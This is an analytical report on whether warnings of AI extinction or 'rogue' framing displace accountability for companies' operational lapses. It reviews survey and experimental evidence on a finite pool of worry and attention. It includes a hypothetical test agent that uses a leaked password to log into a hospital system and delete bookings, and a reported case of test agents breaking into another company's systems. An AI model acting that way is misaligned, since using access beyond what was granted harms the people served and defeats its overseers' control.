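# Does catastrophic-risk framing crowd out operational accountability for AI failures?

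## What the crowding-out argument claims, and who makes it

Since 2023, scientists and the heads of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems have regularly warned in public that AI could wipe out humanity. Some academics, journalists and officials object that these warnings do harm. Their objection, called the crowding-out argument, is that while the public thinks about extinction or runaway machines, AI companies escape questions about ordinary failures, such as a test that engineers set up badly, an alert that staff dismissed or a breach that managers disclosed late. The question for this report is whether presenting AI as a possible catastrophe does make it less likely that anyone answers for the concrete failures of the firms that build and run it.

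Writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk as if the words meant the same thing, a habit that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace through critics and believers alike. Catastrophic-risk framing is the presentation of AI mainly as a possible cause of extinction or mass disaster, and extinction framing is its strongest form. Rogue-agent framing is narrower. It describes a particular AI failure as the act of a system that escaped or disobeyed, whether or not anyone mentions extinction. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long series of actions without a person approving each one.)

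An operational lapse is a concrete failure in how people built, tested, secured, monitored or disclosed a system. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use "AI model hazards" for a similar idea, conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible. Operational accountability means identifying who was responsible for a lapse, making them explain it, and imposing consequences or requiring repairs. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development or use caused harm or nearly did.

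Suppose a software company tests an agent on a copy of a hospital's appointment system. An engineer has left the password to the real system in the test folder. The agent finds it, logs in and deletes four thousand bookings. A monitoring tool raised an alert that morning, but nobody stopped the test. One journalist writes that the event is an early sign of machines slipping out of human control, perhaps permanently. Another writes that a rogue agent broke out of its test and attacked a hospital. A third writes that the company left a live password in a test folder, ignored an alert and took six days to tell the hospital. Only the third journalist's readers know whom to ask for an explanation. One article could include all three accounts, but critics claim that in practice coverage of what the machine did displaces coverage of what the company did.

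### From "extinction" to "rogue"

The dispute took its present shape on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, though few of the critics gave it credit for that.

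The editors of *Nature* replied the next month in an editorial excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about risk. In August, the AI researcher Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender listed harms from AI in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and housing discrimination. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that draws regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

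Ryan Calo, a law professor, also argued in the magazine Undark that pointing to a hypothetical threat is much easier for a company than fixing its current products, which takes staff and money and displeases shareholders. A year later, BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) stated the mechanism most plainly: privacy hazards and misinformation look trivial next to human annihilation, so people stop paying attention to them.

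The argument returned to prominence in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI might kill everyone within the decade, and after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026) responded in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that talk of existential risk was "highly convenient" for companies facing opposition to their data centres and to AI in classrooms. Bender had told the BBC much the same in May, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In October the science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect that the industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that critics should contest the framing before they argue about probabilities (*We’re all going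 to die, but not from AI*).

By then many critics were objecting instead to how AI failures were described. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and much of the coverage called them "rogue". Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objected that the word blames the breach on the agents' autonomy and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, wrote that calling agents rogue lets companies "off the hook". Anika Collier Navaroli, in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, blamed reporters for copying the companies' habit of describing AI in human terms. Nguyen and colleagues warned that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it".

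These critics differ on how independent AI is. Higgins denies that AI can take independent actions at all. Singh accepts that the agents had real freedom to choose how to pursue a task, but still holds the company responsible because it set the limits and was supposed to maintain them. Singh's position seems stronger because it doesn't depend on settling what agents are.

Hanna and Bender wrote of machines "possibly going rogue" as a fantasy about the future, and Swoboda and colleagues record "AI going rogue" as a label for one of the standard routes to extinction. By the autumn of 2026, reporters were applying the word "rogue" to things that had already happened. The harms in dispute had also changed. In 2023 the neglected harms were mostly bias, surveillance and misinformation, which have little to do with machines escaping control. A break-in by a company's own AI agents is a present harm,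 and people who fear catastrophe also see it as an example of what they fear.

So evidence about extinction talk does not settle the complaint about "rogue", or vice versa. A study might find that people who read about extinction still worry about biased software, without showing whom they blame for a break-in. The two framings are also separable in practice. Coxon used extinction framing at full strength and still blamed companies, which he accused of "gambling with our lives". Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), dismissed the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism and in the same article reported researchers' calls for a slowdown. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) described agents escaping their makers' control, language that on the critics' account should have softened the demand for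 regulation, but still concluded that governments should regulate aggressively.

### The argument in numbered steps

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, made the most careful attempt to state the argument before testing it. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development.) They reconstructed what they call the Distraction Argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future systems. The conclusion is that such talk distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

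For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether existential-risk talk caused it and, if so, whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who played risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument "largely unsupported", but grant that some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk are real.

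The verdict is fair to the argument as the critics had put it, with little evidence of cause and effect. It is weaker as a finding that no distraction occurs. Interest in present harms may have held steady or grown alongside extinction talk and still have grown less than it would have otherwise, and a list of bills cannot rule that out. Nor does any of the four effects concern blame for a particular failure, which became the main complaint in 2026. An argument that covers both generations of critics, and that ends in accountability, would run like this:

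1. People who hear AI presented as a possible catastrophe worry less about operational lapses.
2. Journalists, officials and the public spend attention on catastrophe that they would otherwise have spent on lapses.
3. People who hear a failure described as the act of a rogue machine hold the company less responsible for it.
4. Lawmakers who have catastrophe in mind choose remedies that do little about ordinary lapses.
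5. Therefore operational lapses go unanswered more often than they otherwise would.

Each of the four premises can be true or false independently of the others. News coverage may shift away from data breaches without readers worrying about them any less. An incident may get weeks of coverage in which nobody asks who ignored the alert, so blame is misdirected despite the attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments on extinction warnings bear on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential AI risk lowers concern about AI's present harms. Those experiments could refute the hypothesis without affecting the legal scholar Kate Klonick's argument about remedies. Rejecting the conclusion requires addressing all four premises, because any one of them might be enough to let some lapses go unaddressed.

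Defenders of the argument also need to show that public worry or blame affects what happens to companies, since it may not influence the people who enforce the law. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has made the critics' point himself. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson described humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability, and that the commission has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. If many officials share Ferguson's view, "rogue" headlines could mislead many readers without weakening accountability much.

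### Motive and effect

None of the five steps refers to anyone's intentions, though much of the public dispute is about them. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, writes of "deliberate strategies of distraction", though his first examples are university ethics centres and safety-testing bodies that take the place of legislation. Other critics do not make this charge. Calo thought most signers of the 2023 statement were sincere, and knew many of them. Lennard sets aside what the executives believe and argues from what their talk allows them to avoid.

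In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest defence of the warners' sincerity. He offers three reasons. First, experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Second, the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he did not work in technology. Third, Alexander argues that the warnings would be a remarkably stupid corporate plot. Swoboda and colleagues make the related point that a company that frightens the public about AI invites regulation of the AI it already sells.

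This is a strong answer to the charge of conspiracy, and the 2013 debate is especially hard to explain away. But one of the theories Alexander rejects is that companies want extinction to take up newspaper space that might otherwise go to plagiarism or water use, and he answers it only as a claim about what companies want. Extinction coverage takes up that space regardless of who prompts it or why. A cynical warning might not distract anyone, and sincerity may even make the effect larger, since editors have better reason to give space to independent scientists who mean what they say than to a sales pitch.

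Critics of catastrophic-risk framing also face accusations of bad motive. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. Nick Clegg, while at Meta, was among those who said that current problems deserved full attention, and Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. None of this is evidence against the critics' premises, since an interested party can get them right as easily as anyone. But motive does matter in deciding what companies should answer for. If a company's managers chose the word "rogue" to avoid liability, they should answer for that choice too, even if it fooled no one.

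### Caring about both

The most common reply to the critics is that nobody has to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and addressing present harms. The title of Jan Brauner and Alan Chan's TIME essay, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), goes on to say that this is no reason to stop talking about present harms. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price supports the reply with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors broke this rule when they dismissed concerns held by leading scientists in the field. He asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them, since good regulation has to deal with both.

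Price's advice is hard to fault, but the critics' claim is about how people respond to the warnings, and one can accept the advice and still expect people not to follow it. Calo had answered the same question a year earlier. He said that we can attend to both in theory, but that money and attention are finite in practice, and he noted that the signers of the extinction statement had themselves asked for a "priority".

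Price concedes that time and money are finite and recommends that specialists in near and distant risks work together. That helps when one fix reduces both kinds of risk. A rule about who may halt a dangerous test, for example, would have protected the hospital's bookings, and would matter much more if the agent were more capable. Working together helps less when the two kinds of risk need different work. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think ineffective. In such cases, an hour or a dollar spent on one risk is unavailable for the other, and Price's principle gives a strong reason to spend it on the larger disaster. A regulator can use the principle to decide which risks to consider, but not to work out how many she, or the newspapers she reads, can pay attention to at once.

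## Does worry about one threat reduce worry about another?

The first premise of the crowding-out argument is that talk of catastrophe makes people worry less about operational lapses. This is a special case of what psychologists call the finite pool of worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the hypothesis that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so they worry less about other threats when they become more worried about one. Most of the evidence concerns climate change, because researchers wanted to know whether recessions, the COVID-19 pandemic and wars would make people stop caring about it.

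The finite pool of worry hypothesis is about how worried people feel about the older threat, not how real they think it is. A separate hypothesis, about attention, is that they read or talk about it less. A woman whose husband is in hospital may read nothing about the climate for a month and still be as worried about it as ever when a pollster rings. Several studies that researchers cite for or against the worry hypothesis measured attention or belief instead.

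### The farmer experiment

*The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) credited the idea that worry about one threat reduces worry about another to a 1991 paper by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. Weber had applied the idea to environmental concern in 1997, and the 2004 study tried it out on fourteen farmers in the Argentine Pampas.

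The farmers received maps and descriptions of two imaginary farms, each with six lots, and chose a crop for every lot. They then read a seasonal forecast of La Niña conditions, which meant a very dry spring, and made the choices again. Both times they rated how worried they were about four things, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Apart from the forecast, the second round was identical to the first. Their average ratings were:

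| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |

Worry about politics fell by half a point while worry about the climate rose by almost a whole one, and Hansen and colleagues took this as some evidence of a finite pool of worry. The evidence is thin, because the fall in political worry was statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. No comparison group did the exercise twice without a forecast, so political worry may have fallen just because the farmers were answering the same question again. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of -0.50 in the first round and -0.47 in the second. Neither correlation passes the usual 5% test, which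 requires one stronger than about 0.53 in a group of fourteen.

The ratings for input prices are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Worry about prices rose by 1.8 points, twice as much as worry about the climate, although the exercise gave the farmers no new information about prices. The four averages added up to 28.9 before the forecast and 31.3 after it, so total worry grew. The finite pool hypothesis could still hold if other worries, such as those about health or children, shrank to make room. But there is always some other worry that nobody asked about, so this defense makes the hypothesis very hard to test.

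The experiment still became a standard citation. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change*, described it but omitted the number of farmers and the rise in worry about input prices. As a larger example, Weber noted that the share of Americans who called climate change a "very serious" problem held at 47% until the spring of 2008 but had dropped to 35% by October 2009, after the financial crash. Weber concluded that campaigners who frighten people about global warming may make them less concerned about other risks. Critics of extinction talk now give AI researchers much the same warning.

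### What would separate the two hypotheses

The rival hypothesis is affect generalization. Ekinci and Van Lange, who compare the two, describe it as the idea that worry about one issue may spread to others and raise a person's general level of worry. Someone who has just had a fright watches for danger, and other dangers seem worse too.

A fall in average worry about one threat does not show that worry about another displaced it. Americans became less worried about the climate as the economy collapsed, but the subject also became more partisan over the same years, which could have lowered the average on its own. The finite pool hypothesis predicts, more specifically, that the people whose worry about the new threat rose most will be the people whose worry about the old one fell.

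Suppose two neighbours, Rosa and Tom, answer a survey before and during an epidemic. Both start with a climate worry of 4 out of 5, and by the second survey their average is 3.5. Rosa is now terrified of the virus, while Tom is not worried about it. If Rosa's climate worry dropped to 3 and Tom's stayed at 4, the result supports the finite pool hypothesis. If Tom's dropped instead, the result counts against it, even though the average is the same.

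With thousands of people instead of two, a researcher can fit a line through everyone's answers:

change in old worry = *a* + *b* × change in new worry

Here *a* stands for whatever changed everyone's level of worry, such as an election or a mild winter. The quantity in dispute is *b*, which should be negative if worry is finite, positive if worry spreads, and close to zero if the two worries are unrelated. An average mixes *a* and *b*, so it can mislead in either direction. For example, climate worry might hold steady through a pandemic because the pandemic reduced it while a summer of wildfires increased it.

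The formula uses changes in worry because some people generally worry more than others. In any single survey, the people most worried about the virus will probably also be among those most worried about climate change, even if each person's pool of worry is strictly limited. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones removes this difference between people. Something else in a person's life, such as losing a job, could still have changed both worries at once, and only an experiment can rule that out.

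### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 gave researchers a far better chance to test this than a paper exercise, because within a few weeks almost everyone faced a new and serious threat that had little to do with the climate.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change detectably. Answers to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced on four of five questions about whether climate change is real and caused by people. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19, but the two were almost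 level for the UK's future. Over the same period, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the pandemic permanently pushed climate change out of people's minds. But they measure worry only indirectly, since someone can think climate change is as serious as it was last year and still worry about it less often. Evensen and colleagues called for measures closer to emotion. Their result is also an average, and the school climate strikes, the Australian wildfires and a British law committing the country to net-zero emissions all came between the two surveys. Any of these might have offset a decline caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubted this, because only 3% of respondents reported that they or a relative had joined a strike, and people who had heard about the strikes or the fires had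 not changed their views of the severity of climate change any differently from people who hadn't.

In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) measured worry directly in Norway. They used the answers of 7,998 members of a national panel who had rated their worry about climate change in January 2020, before the virus reached the country, and again in January 2021. Among everyone who answered in each year, including people who took part only once, average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 out of 5. Taken alone, this drop would seem to support the finite pool idea.

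But among the 2,065 panel members who had also said how much they worried about catching the virus themselves and about a relative catching it, climate worry had not fallen further in those who worried more. The correlation between worry about relatives and the change in climate worry was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The age pattern also doesn't fit the idea that worry about the virus reduced worry about the climate. Norwegians born in 1980 or later were no less worried about the virus than most of their elders, yet their climate worry did not fall significantly.

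Gregersen and colleagues measured fear of infection only once, in January 2021, but hardly any Norwegian can have been worried about catching the virus a year earlier, so the 2021 level is close to the change over that year. A more serious problem is that they may have asked about the wrong fear. Norway had few deaths, respondents were not very afraid of infection, and after several waves many may have grown numb to it. A restaurant owner in Bergen might have had no fear of the virus but worried a great deal about the rent. The Norwegian data count against the claim that fear of infection reduced people's worry about the climate, but they can't show whether money troubles did.

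Sisco and colleagues came closest to the ideal test. They surveyed people in six cities in the United States, Italy and China as the pandemic arrived, asking how much they worried about various threats and how much attention they paid to them. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, an earlier presentation of the project by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, reports about 20,000 survey responses between December 2019 and August 2020, 15,000 of them from repeated surveys, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, that person's worry about climate change tended to be higher too, so *b* in the formula was positive. Attention moved the opposite way, with climate change and terrorism taking up less of the news and of Twitter as COVID-19 took up more.

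The shifts were small. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* relates people's answers to the daily number of new cases, on a logarithmic scale. For each step up that scale, worry about the climate rose by 0.01 and how much people thought about it fell by 0.01. Worry about terrorism barely changed. The data are therefore better evidence that worry about the climate did not fall than that fear of a virus makes people much more afraid of everything else. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber, who had done more than anyone to popularise the hypothesis, co-wrote the paper.

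Two other studies also suggest that worry about one threat does not reduce worry about another. Ádám Stefkovics and Olivér Hortay's *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs* (2022) uses a survey of the EU countries and the UK from autumn 2020, in which people deeply concerned about COVID-19 were also more concerned about climate change. The title is too strong for a single survey, because people who tend to worry about everything would produce the same pattern. In an experiment described briefly in *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), Berazneva and colleagues gave young American adults accurate figures on the pandemic's harm to health and the economy in their own states. This did not reduce the participants' environmental concern. The experiment avoids the survey's problem with habitual worriers, but reading statistics is much milder than living through a pandemic.

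Some reviewers still call the evidence mixed, as *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* does when discussing young people's mental health, partly because they count falls in online discussion and media attention along with falls in worry. A Twitter study by Smirnov and Hsieh, often cited in support of the finite pool of worry, also measured what people posted. If attention is finite and worry isn't, a reviewer who combines the two measures will find conflicting results.

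### War, and a contrary result from Nanjing

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provided a second test. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compared surveys of the 27 EU countries from January and autumn 2022. Fear of climate change had risen in 19 countries, stayed the same in eight and fallen in none. The summer of 2022 was Europe's hottest on record at the time, which might by itself explain the rise. The increase was slightly smaller in countries closer to the fighting, where people had most reason to fear the war, and this gives some support to the idea of a finite pool of worry. If the war did reduce climate worry there, the effect was too weak to produce a fall in any country.

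Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 adults in Ukraine from September and October 2023. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about suffering bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Just over half rated the war's impact at 10, and 56% of them were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those who rated the impact at 5 or below. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low climate worry were 2.35 times higher among those who rated the impact at 10. Błaszczyk and Dyczek interpret this as a sign that the worst experiences of war sensitise people to other dangers.

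The finding is striking because, if worry were a finite pool, people in a country under bombardment should have little left for the climate. But it doesn't establish that war makes people more worried about the climate. There was only one survey and no pre-war data, so the link could reflect people who worry about everything or who give extreme answers to any question. The link also appeared only at the very top of the war-impact scale. Among people who rated the war's impact between 6 and 9, 40% had high climate worry, the lowest share of the three groups, and after adjustment they did not differ reliably from those least affected by the war. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the war itself when they considered environmental disaster, since the Kakhovka dam had been destroyed that June.

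The most recent test, *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It looked at air pollution because people see it and cough from it, unlike climate change. It compared 508 residents of Nanjing interviewed in 2018 and 2019 with 500 surveyed in 2022. The later group thought air pollution significantly less dangerous to their health, as the finite pool hypothesis predicts. The air had become cleaner in the meantime, but neither estimated exposure nor greater trust in the government's ability to control pollution explained the difference.

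Still, the two samples were made up of different people, and the first group was interviewed face to face while the second filled in an online form. Liu and colleagues got the same result after reweighting the samples to match the city's population, but they accept that the design cannot show whether any individual's worry changed. They also cite a worldwide poll in which the share of people naming pollution as the greatest threat to their daily safety fell from 0.62% in 2019 to 0.38% in 2021, while the share naming a health risk rose from 14.67% to 19.57%. Each person could name only one threat, so a rise in the share naming health risks had to reduce the share naming something else. Someone who had become more afraid of pollution could still have named a health risk.

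There appears to be no meta-analysis of this work. Support for a finite pool of worry comes mostly from one very small experiment, averages and rankings. Studies that could check whether the same people gained one worry and lost another, such as those in Norway and in Sisco and colleagues' six cities, did not find this pattern. The critics' first premise would need worry about one threat to reduce worry about another as a general rule, which on present evidence is probably false, at least for large public threats.

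### From separate threats to two risks of one technology

That doesn't yet settle the question for AI because, as Liu and colleagues point out, researchers have mostly used the two hypotheses to explain risks that have little to do with each other, like a virus and a warming climate. Extinction and a leaked database, by contrast, are risks of the same technology, and often of the same company's products.

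This should make worry more likely to spread. In Sisco and colleagues' data, people's worry about the economy and jobs rose roughly six times as steeply with case numbers as their worry about the climate. Much of that extra worry was reasonable, because the pandemic was closing businesses. Similar reasoning applies to AI. Someone who comes to believe that a company may lose control of its next system has a reason to doubt whether it can secure the present one. If an article about machines escaping human control reports that an agent deleted a hospital's bookings, its readers are unlikely to think better of the company's password security.

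Closely related risks are also easier to compare, however, which could support the critics. BMJ's writers had this kind of contrast in mind: even people with plenty of worry to spare may rate a small danger lower when they see it beside an enormous one. Liu and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened in Nanjing, where smog seemed less threatening beside a deadly infection. They add that people tend to trade one risk off against another when both belong to a single decision, as nuclear power and climate change do. A speaker who mentions extinction in passing doesn't present listeners with such a decision. If the speaker asks whether a regulator should spend its budget on extinction or on data breaches, a fall in concern about breaches would be much less surprising.

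The size of the shock also matters. The pandemic shut people in their homes for months, and most of them kept worrying about the climate. Most people encounter extinction warnings in a headline or a few minutes of a podcast, so even if worry were finite, these warnings would take up little of it.

However, worry about climate change may be unusually hard to shift. Evensen and colleagues suggested that, since the studies of the 2008 recession, it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Few people have a settled worry about whether an AI company's staff read their security alerts. Newer and weaker concerns may shift more easily, in either direction, so the steadiness of climate worry is only a rough guide to how extinction warnings affect concern about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi measured that effect directly.

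## Does attention to one threat reduce attention to another?

Attention can be scarce even if worry has no obvious limit, which fits what Sisco and colleagues found during the pandemic. A newspaper's front page holds only a handful of stories, a legislative committee has limited hours for hearings, and a regulator with six investigators can't assign all six to two cases at once. Editors can add pages and legislatures can hire staff, but those changes take time. The critics' second premise, that catastrophic risk takes up attention that operational lapses would otherwise get, requires only that attention be scarce.

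### Limited room for public problems

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) gave the idea its best-known form in *The rise and fall of social problems*. They argued that problems, and the people who promote them, compete for scarce public attention in the news media and other "arenas". Each arena can deal with only so many problems at once, a limit they called its carrying capacity. Success in one arena helps in the others. For example, a front-page story may prompt a hearing, which gives reporters something new to write about. A problem also needs a steady supply of drama to stay in view.

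The model predicts that attention will be uneven. Geels and Penna, quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, describe a hierarchy in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and campaigners keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. On this view, the number of AI problems could double without much change in how many the public discusses. An agent that escapes its makers is much more dramatic than a password left in a test folder, unless a reporter finds a way to make the password story dramatic.

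Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, called competition between issues zero-sum, meaning that one issue can rise only at the expense of others. An American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough time for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of the New York Times had room for eight stories and a photograph, or seven and two photographs. Even survey respondents who could name as many important problems as they liked named no more than four or five on average.

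One objection is that the total amount of news can grow. CNN was already broadcasting around the clock in 1992, and a website can publish as many articles as its staff can write. Zhu replied that the new outlets had produced more material without clearly covering more issues, and that the audience still had only 24 hours in a day. That reply is convincing for the general public but less so for accountability, which doesn't always depend on a mass audience. A newsletter with three hundred readers could get a company investigated if one of them works for the regulator.

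Zhu tested the theory on the three problems that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. The data were weekly counts of stories on the New York Times front page and three evening newscasts, and polls asking people to name the country's most important problem. With a single rival issue, Zhu's model is:

change in *P* = *b* × (*M* × *Q*) − *c* × (*N* × *P*)

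*P* is the share of people who name the main issue, and *Q* is the share who name its rival. *M* and *N* are the amounts of news about the main issue and the rival. All values on the right side of the equation are from the previous week. The first term represents people who switch from the rival to the main issue because of news about the main issue, and the second represents people who switch the other way. Each term multiplies the amount of news by a share of people because news about an issue can persuade only those who aren't yet concerned about it. If nobody names the rival, no amount of news about the main issue adds anyone.

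The deficit and the war competed for public attention, as the theory predicts. War news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the allies built up their forces, while deficit news drew them back around the government shutdown of October 1990. Contrary to the theory, more people became concerned about the recession when reporters covered the war or the deficit, probably because the stories often speculated about damage to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but only the two between the war and the deficit were statistically significant.

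These results give modest support to the zero-sum theory. Zhu had only sixteen polls for 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. The polls also allowed only one answer, like the worldwide poll on threats to daily safety. The recession result is more useful for the question about AI than the overall score, because it shows that coverage of one problem can increase attention to another when reporters connect the two. Zhu also cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that coverage of each either had no effect on the others or reinforced them.

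### More stories, smaller share

Arguments about crowding out often go wrong because one side counts stories and the other looks at each topic's share of coverage. The figures below are invented and describe two years of a newspaper's AI coverage.

| Subject of the story | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms, including lapses | 120 (60%) | 180 (30%) |
| Catastrophe | 20 (10%) | 240 (40%) |
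| Products, business and the rest | 60 (30%) | 180 (30%) |
| All AI stories | 200 | 600 |

Coverage of present harms rose by half while its share of AI coverage fell by half, so defenders of extinction warnings can truthfully cite the first figure and critics the second.

When accountability depends on bringing a lapse to light, what matters is the number of stories about it, not their share of coverage. A hospital manager needs only one good article to learn that a supplier left live passwords in a test folder, however many others the paper ran about extinction. Share matters when time or space is fixed. If a committee questions a chief executive for three hours and spends two of them on whether AI will kill everyone, one hour is left for the passwords, however many articles the members' staff have collected.

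The number of lapses matters too. Suppose that companies had 100 lapses worth reporting in the first year and 300 in the second, because far more people were using their products. The paper's coverage would then have fallen from 1.2 stories per lapse to 0.6. Follow-up reporting, which is often how the public learns whether anyone fixed the problem, would probably decline first.

None of these figures measures crowding out, because they don't show what the newspaper would have printed without the extinction stories. If fear of extinction led the newspaper to hire three AI reporters, some of the 60 extra stories about present harms may exist because of that fear. If the same two reporters wrote everything, they might have produced 250 stories about present harms in a year without extinction news. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs something that changes the amount of extinction news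 for reasons unrelated to the present harms.

### What people posted during the pandemic

Smirnov and Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021 and presented the results as support for the finite pool of worry, according to Stony Brook University's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those they posted contained less fear, anger and negative feeling.

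The fall in the number of tweets shows that climate change lost attention. The change in tone could reflect less worry, or just a change in who was posting. Suppose that on an ordinary day frightened members of the public post 300 climate tweets, while newsrooms, universities and charities post 700 calm ones. A wave of infections arrives, and the frightened people switch half their tweets to the virus. That leaves 150 frightened tweets out of 850, so the fearful share drops from 30% to about 18% even though nobody has become less afraid of climate change. The Norwegian and six-city surveys avoided this problem by questioning the same people more than once.

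A larger follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covered nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022. It scored emotion with three standard word lists and controlled for media coverage of climate, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 presidential election. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets again declined when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, which would be consistent with people paying less attention to the virus as it became less new. The controls address several rival explanations, but the decline could also reflect a change in who was tweeting.

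Attention to climate change also fell on Facebook. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that American users shared from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again. The 80% drop is far larger than the tiny changes in belief that Evensen and colleagues measured in Britain over much the same months. Hilgartner and Bosk's point about drama would also predict the brief recovery, since the fires gave people something new to share.

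### From attention back to concern

Losing attention to a threat may do harm even if people can stop discussing it and stay just as worried. *Attention Increases Environmental Risk Perception* (Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven, 2020) reports experiments in which merely attending to a risk made it seem worse.

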